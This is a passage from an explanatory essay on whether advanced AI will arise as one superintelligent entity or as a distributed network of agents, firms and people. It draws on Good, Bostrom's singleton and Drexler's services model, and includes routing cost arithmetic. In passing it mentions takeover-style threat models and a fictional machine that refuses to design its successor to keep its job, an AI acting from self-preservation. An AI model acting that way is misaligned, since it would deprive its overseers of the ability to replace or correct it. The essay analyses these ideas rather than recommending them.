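# Will advanced AI be a distributed human-machine system or a single entity?

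## What does it mean to say that AI will be distributed and not a single entity?

Many writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect a single entity, a machine mind with goals of its own that becomes far more capable than any person. Others expect AI to be distributed across a network of AI programs, firms and people, each doing part of the work, with no one mind at the centre. With a single entity, safety depends mostly on the machine's goals and on whoever switches it on. Contracts, technical standards and audits matter a great deal more in a network, where one well-behaved component may do little to make the whole system safe.

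Both pictures are decades old, and in their original sources they overlap more than later retellings suggest.

### Where the two pictures come from

The single-entity picture goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

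This argument has a gap because Good compares the machine with one clever man, but designing a computer takes many people. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) put the number of engineers behind a new chip at about 400, and the price of a modern chip factory at perhaps more than $2 billion. A machine could outperform each engineer individually and still be less capable than the team, the factory and the suppliers combined. It might surpass them soon afterwards, by running faster or in many copies, but that requires a further argument.

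Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, did much to popularise the word "singularity" for the moment when machines overtake people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Readers tend to remember the one in which a computer becomes "awake". In another, large computer networks "and their associated users" wake up together as a superhuman entity. The other two were very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building a pure AI.

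The best-known modern version is in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom (2014) asks whether people could build a "seed" AI, a first program that then improves itself, in a way that lets them survive the result. In an article of the same year, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) wrote of a seed AI that "will grow up to be superintelligent". He argues in *Superintelligence* that the first superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to form a singleton, his term for a world with one decision-making body at the top that no rival can challenge. The book also covers collective superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips anything that exists now. According to a reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 5*, such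 a system improves when someone adds more intellects or organises them better. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't require a single machine, because the danger in a singleton lies in unified decision-making, which a system with many parts can also have.

The distributed picture is older and has more varied sources. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider compared people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. He had logged his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding papers, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements. He thought computers could take over this work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. He also imagined future libraries as "thinking centers"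 connected by fast communication lines.

Licklider expected the partnership between people and machines to be temporary. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership might last 15 years, a figure that "may be 10 or 500". Good also expected people and machines working closely together to produce the best intellectual work until the ultraintelligent machine arrived. The founders of the two rival pictures therefore agreed about the order of events. Much of the present dispute is about how long the partnership will last and whether it has to end.

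Two later ideas also contributed to the distributed picture. In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed that one can build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself". Because this theory describes the inside of a single mind, it supports the distributed picture less than its title suggests. The second idea is the global brain, a phrase Peter Russell coined in 1982. In the 1990s the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and others developed it into a theory that the internet joins people and machines into one information-processing system that organises itself and that nobody commands. This theory is also an ambiguous source for the distributed picture, since a brain is usually a single thing.

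In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the vision of a "single, titanic mind" is almost certainly wrong. They expect intelligence to grow like a city, out of billions of people and many more AI agents.

### Models, tools, agents and orchestrators

A model is a program that a developer has trained on large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. It does nothing between requests. Australia's Department of Industry (2025), in its page on the *International AI safety report 2025*, defines general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, like writing, coding, translating or generating images. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people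 can.

A tool is something outside a model that the model can use, such as a search engine, a database or a bank's payment service. An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps and uses tools to act. When a model would only list flights, an agent books one, reads the confirmation and changes the booking if the time clashes with a meeting. An orchestrator is a program or agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a common form, in which a lead agent delegates research, debugging and building to other agents that work in parallel.

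These words are slippery in two ways. A thousand agents need not mean a thousand models, because all of them may be copies of one model with different instructions. And an agent can serve as a tool for another agent. Agents already cooperate efficiently on those terms, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models. They stumble when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. (Minsky's "agents" are a different thing altogether, processes too simple to need any thought.)

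### Five separate claims

When someone says that AI will be distributed, they may mean any of the following:

1. Many parts. The system has separable components, such as several models or agents.
2. Many owners. Different parties control those components.
3. Human parts. People do some of the work inside the system.
4. Gradual progress. Capability builds up step by step, with no sudden jump.
5. No sentience. Neither the machines nor the system as a whole can feel anything.

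None of these claims follows from another, as a few cases show, but people often argue for one and then assume the rest.

An AI system can be made up of many agents and still have a single owner. To launch its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic publicised a run in which 1,000 agents worked on Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a formal version of the known proof, which a computer can check line by line. One agent led and 999 assisted, with no human directing them, and they finished in 30 hours, according to *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026). People chose the theorem and built the setup but took no part once the work began. The run is not a sign that power over AI will be dispersed, because sharing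 work among many agents does not spread control of the system among many owners.

Even a product that looks like one assistant may be several systems. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* explains that separate AI systems screen requests for misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they detect a problem, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the conversation and the user gets a notice. One company controls all of these systems.

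A system can include people among its parts and still have a single owner. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes groups of employees who set the strategy while Claude carries out the work in a shared workspace, a division of labour close to Licklider's. Anthropic tested the arrangement internally, so the staff, the agents and the model all came under one firm. A system can also have several owners and no people among its parts. In its study of multiagent systems, Anthropic expects some institutions to become hybrids of people and AI, and others, where agents win on speed or cost, to become agent-only. If two retailers' purchasing agents negotiated with each other overnight, the system would have two owners and no people. Several governments could also jointly own a single model, which would have many owners but hardly any parts.

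The pace of progress is also separate from whether AI is distributed, although the two are often paired. In an essay on Edge, Bostrom contrasted a transition that is "abrupt and singular" with one that is "more gradual and multi-polar". But a distributed system could also arrive abruptly. Vinge wrote that, if networks became widespread enough, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". A single machine could also advance gradually. In reply to a story about a machine that refuses to design its successor because it wants to keep its job, Good pointed out that the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

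Evans and colleagues spend little time on these distinctions. They describe an agent that meets a hard problem, starts copies of itself, hands them subtasks and recombines the results. They also propose that AI systems under different branches of government should check one another and check those of private firms. An agent that copies itself has many parts, but one company could run every such agent in the world. Mutual checking needs many owners, so the existence of copying agents is no evidence that it will come about.

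A "federated human-machine system" is one in which the claims about parts, owners and people are all true. People, organisations and AI components under separate control cooperate through agreed interfaces to do what none of them could do alone. This resembles a federation of states, in which each state keeps its own government under some common rules. Federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stays on many separate machines, is unrelated. The description does not require slow progress or rule out sentience.

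### Why sentience is a separate matter

Sentience is the capacity to feel, for instance to feel pain. The claim that no part of the system is sentient can't be literally true if people are among its parts, so it must be about the machines and the system as a whole.

The arguments that a machine could become dangerous do not require it to feel anything, although Vinge's language of waking up can suggest that the danger begins when feeling does. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and leaves open whether it is conscious and whether it runs on one computer or a network of them. He does exclude companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Good also treated whether a machine could feel pain as an ethical question,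 separate from what the machine could do.

To plan, a system needs a representation of the current situation, a way to predict where each action would lead, and a rule for ranking the results. A chess program has all of these, and few people think it minds losing. Current agents can sustain this kind of work for much longer. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), the researcher Nicholas Carlini reports setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. They worked in parallel "without active human intervention", and the result could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whether or not any of the agents felt anything.

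A system can also do harm without being conscious. Evans and colleagues observe that a corporation acts with a collective agency that no individual member can fully control. Few people believe that corporations have feelings, yet corporations have done a lot of damage. Some philosophers would reserve words like "wants" and "intends" for conscious beings, and they may be right about the words, but an agent can empty a bank account whether or not those words apply to it.

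Sentience does matter to what people would owe the machines. Good wondered whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete. Knowing that an AI system is distributed across many simple parts does not tell us whether the whole can feel. In Minsky's theory, mindless parts make up human minds, which do feel, even though "there's no place that knows everything" in the brain, a remark quoted in Closer to Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind*.

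### One insurance claim, layer by layer

In an imaginary example of the federated arrangement, a pipe bursts in a woman's kitchen. She photographs the damage, uploads a plumber's invoice through her insurer's app and claims £4,000.

The app runs on a cloud provider's computers. Nobody there reads the claim, but if those computers fail, everything that depends on them stops. The insurer's orchestrator sends the photographs and the invoice to a general model, which an AI developer rents out by the request. The model returns a summary and an estimated repair cost. The insurer wrote the instructions for this step, but the developer trained the model and may replace it next month.

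The orchestrator also passes the file to a fraud agent from an outside vendor. This agent searches past claims, compares the photographs with others on record, reads the dates stored in the image files, and returns a score with a one-line explanation. The vendor does not disclose its methods. It may also have built its agent on the same general model that wrote the summary, in which case the summary and the score look independent but come from the same model.

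Meanwhile, a payment agent run by the insurer's bank verifies the woman's account and prepares a transfer, which a human adjuster must approve before any money moves. The adjuster sees the summary, the estimate and the fraud score on one screen, and can call the claimant or send an inspector. The insurer wrote the policy, chose the vendors and decides which claims need an adjuster's approval, exempting those under £500. A regulator sets deadlines, requires reasons for refusals and can audit the files, but it doesn't handle individual claims.

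Besides the regulator, at least five organisations control part of this system, and the insurer probably assembled it one contract at a time. The fraud agent produces a score, the model writes a summary, and the bank's agent makes a transfer, but no part settles a claim alone. Suppose the clock on the woman's phone was wrong, so her photographs carry last year's date. The fraud score comes back high, and an adjuster with sixty files to clear refuses the claim. She has lost £4,000, although there was no malice or feeling anywhere in the machinery. Who should answer for the error is a separate and difficult question.

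The insurer could also undo most of the federation without any new technology. Buying the fraud vendor would remove one independent party, and raising the £500 limit to £50,000 would remove the adjuster from nearly every claim. The app would look the same to the customer.

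## Why would specialised services and markets produce general AI?

The economic case for the distributed picture is that purchases of specialised services across every kind of work could add up to general AI without anyone building a general machine. The managers at the imaginary insurer, for example, bought a summary, a fraud score and a payment service because each was worth the price, with no intention of building general AI.

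Eric Drexler makes this case at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he calls his model comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

### AI as a product of research and development

Drexler begins with how AI systems are developed. Researchers invent training methods, assemble tests, search for better network designs and lay out chips. These jobs are only loosely connected, and none of them needs a worker who is good at everything. He argues that if advances in AI let people automate any human task piece by piece, they can automate AI research the same way, since it consists of human tasks. The premise that any human task can be automated this way is an assumption, but anyone who expects AGI has more or less accepted it already.

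The result is Good's feedback loop without a single machine that redesigns itself. One program finds a better training method, another tests it, and developers use it to build better programs. Drexler's evidence in 2019 was modest. Automated searches had found some better network designs, but people still had to define the range of designs to search. He nevertheless thought the loop could become very fast, with "no obvious limits" on its pace, so CAIS does not imply that progress will be gradual.

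The programs in this loop provide services. In a talk that shares the report's title, Drexler (2018) describes AI systems as doing something that somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His main example is a translation system. It translates a chemistry textbook better if it understands chemistry well, and a superb system might draw on more history and psychology than any person has learned, but its task ends when the translation is done. Drexler argues that making such a system more efficient also narrows what it does, because any computation that doesn't help the translation is waste. He writes that well-optimised components of an AI development system will likewise have no spare time to think about world domination.

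Developers can separate learning from doing, which supports his case. People use the word "intelligent" both for a child who can learn and for an expert who can perform. In humans the two abilities come together, but a developer can train a model, freeze it and release it, so that it no longer changes while in use.

Drexler argues that general ability comes from services that develop new services. Suppose a hospital wants to plan the use of its operating theatres and no service on the market can do it. Development services would identify what the hospital needs, suggest designs, build one, test it and keep improving it after staff started using it. A collection of services that can always do this can eventually cover any task, even if no single service covers more than a few. In the talk, Drexler said that being comprehensive, the C in CAIS, fills the role of being general, the G in AGI.

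This model includes agents as products. Drexler calls a self-driving car an agent because it has to plan and act, but a development process produced it for a particular job. He concludes that AGI agents, which would modify themselves and pursue broad goals in the world, "offer no compelling value", since services could do anything useful that such an agent could. This is a claim about incentives, and Drexler still expected somebody to build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to.

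Drexler argues that the services would be narrow by analogy with ordinary companies. Organic chemistry and financial management have little knowledge in common, so different people can learn and practise them at the same time, and merging the two jobs would gain almost nothing. He also cites a 2017 translation system in which a managing component passed fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, the networks came to specialise in different features of language, although nobody had assigned them any. This is good evidence that dividing labour is efficient, but weak evidence for a market in services, because all the networks belonged to one model, much like the mindless parts in Minsky's theory.

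### What large language models did to the argument

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, and they turned out to handle a much wider range of tasks than the report would have led readers to expect. In 2019 Drexler wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default". He pointed to the separate networks that recognised faces, played Go and translated French, and found it "difficult to imagine" what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. A few years later, one model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

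Drexler revisited the report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but the new models showed that one system can have a wide range of abilities. He thought this seriously weakened, but did not quite defeat, his argument that a general agent would be needlessly complicated. General agents also looked easier to build than he had expected.

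He kept the rest of his account by arguing that roles can be specialised even when the models are not. A developer can turn a general model into a translator or a coding assistant with some extra training, or just with instructions, and the narrower version can be cheaper and more reliable. That seems right, but it is a bigger change than it may look. In the 2019 version, general ability comes from combining narrow parts, whereas in the revised version somebody builds a general model first and then adapts it to narrow roles. This leaves the owner of the general model in a much stronger position.

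In his more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler is confident again. He writes that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity", and that systems with many components, centred on orchestration, have become dominant.

Drexler's forecasting record is mixed. A critic on the EA Forum page *how and why to read drexler on ai* recalls that he came last in an evaluation of seven futurists' thirty-year predictions from 1995. He had expected people to have complete molecular assemblers and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. He has done better on AI. The newsletter Import AI (2026) credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services.

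### A patchwork that becomes general

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a version of this argument as a warning. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not general individually. An agent that meets a task it can't do passes it to one that can, breaks it into smaller tasks, or buys the missing skill from another agent. At some point the group can do everything that people routinely do, even though nobody has built a single agent that can.

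They illustrate this with a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D runs code to find trends in them, and agent A writes up the results.

The example is now dated, because a single agent with the right tools can search, read documents and run code. Tomašev and colleagues also cite the uneven abilities of individual models, most of which, they write, could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A stronger example would give each agent something that the others can't easily get. B might hold a licence to a private database, while D has permission to run code on a bank's own computers.

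This matters because the hypothesis defines a patchwork as a group whose members each fall short of general intelligence. If one member becomes general, the group may be as capable as before, but it is no longer a patchwork because it contains an AGI. The hypothesis therefore requires groups to reach general capability before any single agent does. Every improvement in individual models makes groups more capable, but also makes it more likely that a single agent will become general first.

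How soon a group of specialised agents could amount to general AI depends a lot on how much work it takes to link them. Developers have reduced that work by writing shared protocols, which are sets of rules for exchanging messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives models a standard way to reach tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents a standard way to find and instruct one another. Connecting ten agents to twenty tools can take 200 separate pieces of software, one for each pair, but a shared standard reduces that to thirty connectors, one for each agent and each tool.

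Tomašev and colleagues think such protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills. If linking agents stays expensive, the network stays sparse and general capability comes later. If linking them becomes nearly free, the network could grow dense very quickly. A better orchestrator, the program that assigns work to agents, might also give an existing set of agents general capability very suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues think general capability could also emerge without an orchestrator.

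People can also belong to a patchwork, but the paper describes their role in two ways that don't fit together very well. In one, people orchestrate the agents and verify their work. In the other, the agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow jobs, such as giving an expert opinion or doing physical work. Tomašev and colleagues count the second arrangement as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. They concede that human participation could make the idea trivial, and they are right to worry, because groups of people and machines in which people do the planning have existed for decades without anyone calling them AGI.

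A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork of agents has no release date, and it may be unclear when it has arrived. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that develop permanent, heavy traffic with one another. However, much of that traffic would pass between companies, so no single company would see all of it.

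### When is a specialist worth paying for?

Tomašev and colleagues base much of their argument on price. They think a frontier model costs too much for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper models that are good enough and use routers, which are programs that choose a model for each request.

Suppose a specialist model charges c for an attempt and checking its answer costs v. A share f of attempts fail, and those tasks go to a frontier model that charges F. The average cost per task is c + v + fF. Sending everything straight to the frontier model costs F, so routing pays when

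c + v < (1 − f)F.

With c = $0.05, v = $0.10, f = 0.1 and F = $1, a task costs $0.25 on average, a quarter of the frontier price. At these prices, routing saves money even with an unreliable specialist, as long as it fails on fewer than 85 per cent of tasks.

All this assumes that the check catches every failure and passes every good answer, and that the frontier model never fails. The table relaxes the assumptions about checking and then changes the frontier price.

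| What changes | Average cost with routing | Frontier model for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| The check rejects one good answer in five | $0.43 | $1.00 |
| The check misses one failure in five, and each miss costs $50 | $1.23 | $1.00 |
| The frontier price falls to $0.10 | $0.16 | $0.10 |

Rejecting good answers sends another 18 in every 100 tasks to the expensive model, but accepting bad ones is much worse. Only two bad answers are accepted per 100 tasks, but at $50 each they add a dollar to the average cost of a task. That dollar overstates the cost of routing, because the frontier model makes mistakes too and only the additional errors should count. The firm that saves money by routing may also not be the one that pays for the errors. When the insurer's system wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer still saves money and the claimant loses £4,000.

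Once the frontier price drops below about 17 cents, routing loses money even with perfect checks. Below 11 cents, even a free specialist wouldn't be worth using, because the check alone would cost more than routing saves. Tomašev and colleagues reply that if frontier models become much cheaper, specialised ones may still be "slightly cheaper", but the difference in price also has to cover checks and failed attempts. If the frontier model costs 10 cents, the specialist costs 8 and one attempt in ten fails, routing saves money only if the check costs less than a cent.

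F drops quickly for any fixed task, but hardly at all for buyers who always want the newest model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same capability. A later version of the paper, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, puts the fall in the price of intelligence at roughly a thousandfold. Yet average prices, weighted by use, had stayed fairly flat, according to a seminar summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). Buyers seem to have spent the gains on better models. As F drops for a fixed task, firms may well hand that task back to a general model, while buyers of the newest models have new work to divide up.

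Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, works through a case with list prices from July 2026 and invented but plausible success rates. A company wants AI to resolve support tickets:

- Claude Sonnet 5 costs $0.24 an attempt and succeeds 75 per cent of the time, which makes $0.32 per resolved ticket.
- GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.132 and succeeds 45 per cent of the time, which makes $0.293.
- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs only $0.044 but succeeds 12 per cent of the time, which makes $0.367, the highest price of the three.

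Trying Luna first and passing its failures to Sonnet resolves 86 per cent of tickets at $0.306 each. Costa counts this as a direct argument for using several suppliers, but the $0.306 excludes the cost of finding out which tickets Luna failed on. If that check cost more than about 1.2 cents a ticket, the pair would lose its cost advantage over Sonnet alone, although it would still resolve more tickets.

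Other results are much more favourable. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The reported costs exclude developers' time. The method also depends on having some way to tell successful runs from failed ones, such as a benchmark's answer key, which an insurance adjuster looking at a burst pipe doesn't have.

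Handing work over also costs money. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, attributes most of an agent's bill to reading, because the software sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and the latest results at every step. Mane cites billing data in which this input accounts for about 85 per cent of a typical session's cost. A frontier model that takes over halfway through a task has to read what came before, so a failed task may cost more than F to rescue.

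This arithmetic assumes that a general model already exists, because F is the price of a model that can handle whatever the specialist can't. Routing explains why firms wouldn't use that model for everything, but not how general AI could arise from parts that lack it. That still requires Drexler's service for developing services, or agents that discover and combine each other's skills, as Tomašev and colleagues describe.

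### Would a large enough collection count as general?

Some researchers would deny that a collection of specialists is intelligent at all. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell hold that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when a physicist applies one inverse square law to gravity, sound and electric charge. They contrast this with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators".

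In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that most human expertise is narrow, like a calculator's. In one experiment Kilov describes, participants read a story about a general who splits up his army to take a fortress. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour, which can be done similarly, with weak rays from several directions. Only 3 of 15 solved it without being told that the story was relevant. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their performance on a surgical simulator. Kilov argues that if people with such narrow skills count as intelligent, so should an "archipelago of experts", a machine system made of millions of specialised modules.

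This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks general intelligence requires the ability to discover something like the inverse square law. But unlike a fixed set of modules, a surgeon who has never used the simulator can get better at it with practice. A system of specialised services therefore needs a way to add new ones. Drexler's model includes one, which makes his argument stronger than a count of the tasks that existing services cover.

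### Specialists made out of general models

General models have already competed in the market with the specialists of 2019, and the specialists have often lost. Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, built its original system entirely on OpenAI's models. According to Costa, seven general models, three of them from other laboratories, later beat that system on Harvey's own legal benchmark.

Harvey, however, now divides work among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead of picking the best one. Its tests found Google's Gemini strongest at drafting and OpenAI's o3 strongest at pre-trial analysis. Harvey's product is still specialised for law, but it runs on general models.

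*MTRouter* (2026) shows the same pattern in more detail, using a router trained to choose a model at each turn of a long task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the router used DeepSeek disproportionately for searching, GPT-5 for running Python code and Kimi for browsing web pages. This division of labour came from modest differences between general models, none of which was built specifically for its role. That is roughly what we would expect from Drexler's revised account.

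Other specialists differ only in their instructions. According to Costa, the drug company Moderna has more than 4,000 custom GPTs. These are versions of ChatGPT that staff set up for particular jobs, so they all come from one supplier.

Much of the routing that firms talk about also runs between general models of different sizes. *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a mid-2026 article by 潘 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the software company Palantir cut computing costs by 97 per cent in one case by moving work from GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, both OpenAI models. Such a saving supports the cost argument for cheap models, but not the idea of a market with many independent specialists.

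### How firms mix models

Surveys and usage data give rather different impressions here. Costa cites a January 2026 survey of 100 executives at very large companies, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenAI. In it, 81 per cent of the companies were testing or using three or more families of models, up from 68 per cent in mid-2025. Costa believes that companies will keep mixing models, because the leading laboratories' models increasingly differ in what they do well.

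Demirer and colleagues looked at what firms bought through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models in one place. More firms used several models than before, but most concentrated their use on a single one. Demirer and colleagues thought this looked more like experimentation than lasting reliance on several models. Both findings can be true because a survey would count a company as using three models even if it did 95 per cent of its work on one and was only trying out the other two. The usage data are better evidence of where the work goes, but they come from 2025, and routers have spread since.

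By mid-2026, AT&T had cut the cost of coding and some other AI tasks by as much as 56 per cent with tools that send employees' requests to cheaper models, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). OpenRouter's automatic router picked a cheap Gemini model about a third of the time and the much stronger GPT-5.5 only about a tenth of the time, 潘 reports. 潘 also quotes a founder of the router company Martian, who warns that it is hard even for a sophisticated router to predict the best model from a user's first message.

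Open models also have a share of this business. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on OpenRouter, found that open models sometimes handled more than 30 per cent of the total. OpenRouter's customers probably want to mix models more than most firms do, so the share elsewhere may well be lower.

Defenders of the distributed picture can accept nearly all of this. In their view, the translator and the fraud checker can run on the same model, as long as each has a bounded job and people can replace it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) supports this from the engineering side. It surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams, and found that they made agents reliable more through the design of the whole system than through better algorithms. A general model also can't replace everything that makes a specialist useful. A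 new model, however capable, doesn't come with a hospital's records, a bank's permission to move money or an insurer's duty to give reasons for a refusal.

This reply supports the claim that advanced AI will have many parts better than the claim that it will have many owners. JPMorgan built an internal portal for more than 200,000 employees so as "not to be beholden to any one model provider", and a large bank can probably avoid such dependence. But Costa estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together take 88 to 89 per cent of what enterprises spend on language models, and only 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed provider in a year. If one of the three withdraws a model, services belonging to hundreds of different owners may have to change at once.

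## Is intelligence itself a product of groups?

Another argument for the distributed picture is that intelligence has always come from groups, so more powerful AI will come from groups too. Unlike the economic case for a network of specialists, this argument does not weaken when general models get cheaper.

Evans and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2026 that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of group rather than better individual brains. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew, regardless of how difficult their habitats were. Language then let each generation build on the last one's knowledge, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy, and they describe the accounting system as "functionally more intelligent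 than he was".

According to Evans and colleagues, large language models continue this history because they learn from the record of people explaining things to one another and arguing. The researchers expect further gains from societies of people and AI agents, in which one person may direct many agents, one agent may serve many people, or many of both may work together. They would govern these societies through roles and rules, much like those in a courtroom.

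The history is suggestive, but it covers only a handful of leaps in intelligence, all by animals with brains. The primate evidence is also a correlation, so large groups may have favoured cleverer animals, or cleverness may have allowed animals to live in larger groups. Evans and colleagues therefore rely quite heavily on newer evidence from inside single AI models.

### Conversation inside one model

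Two of the essay's three authors also worked on this evidence. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied reasoning models, which write out a long trace of their working before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted conversational behaviours in the traces, such as asking and answering questions, switching perspective, disagreeing and reconciling views. A human rater's counts mostly agreed with Gemini's.

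The reasoning models' traces read much more like conversations than those of ordinary models. Repeated questions and answers were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in those of DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model most closely related to it, on the same problems and after correcting for length. On one chemistry problem, R1's trace included the objection "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", while V3 reached a wrong answer without correcting itself.

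To test whether conversation improves reasoning, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model derived from R1. They found a pattern that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle asks for 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy doubled, from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent.

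That is a large effect, but weakening the same pattern lowered accuracy only to 23.8 per cent, even though the traces became much less conversational, so the model's ordinary score evidently did not depend much on conversation. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work more often, so some of the gain may come from checking and have little to do with anything social. When Kim and colleagues tried patterns chosen at random, conversational ones beat non-conversational ones by only about 4 percentage points.

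Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained some copies of a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on dialogues between invented characters and others on monologues, using the same problems and the same correct answers. They then trained both groups on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. After 40 steps the dialogue group scored about 38 per cent and the monologue group 28. The Qwen groups eventually reached similar scores, but with a small Llama model the dialogue group still led by 40 per cent to 18 after 150 steps. Only the format differed, so it must have helped, at least for small models on arithmetic puzzles.

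Evans and colleagues claim too much when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models. In Kim and colleagues' own statistical analysis, social behaviours account for roughly 20 per cent of that advantage.

### Many minds or one useful habit?

A reasoning trace that reads like a conversation need not come from several minds. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a LessWrong post, gives three explanations that fit the results equally well. The model may have learned that certain phrases help it reason. It may contain representations of several reasoners that actually exchange ideas. Or it may combine hypotheses in some other way that happens to produce text resembling conversation. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the traces are a discussion within a simulated group or a single mind simulating a discussion.

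Researchers also disagree about whether traces reflect a model's inner workings. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Another team found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps in some open models' traces had minimal effect on the answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees with the critics, arguing that the company's model reasons "like a human would" and that some well-known negative results came from a quirk of models that are now obsolete.

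If Kambhampati is right, we learn very little about what is inside the model by counting the voices in its trace. Kim and colleagues' intervention partly avoids this problem because they changed the model's internal activity and not just its text. But the intervention does not show that the model contains separate reasoners, and it is safer to interpret the voices as a useful habit.

Even if there were many reasoners, they would all be inside one trained model with one owner. The finding can also count against the view that advanced AI will be distributed, because a developer has less reason to assemble a group if one model can produce arguments and objections to them.

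### Why different models might do better

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that a model's arguments with itself are not enough, because its inner critics all share its training. If the training data left out a chemical interaction, for example, the critics will generally miss it too. They expect deep breakthroughs to come from teams of AI agents that differ from one another.

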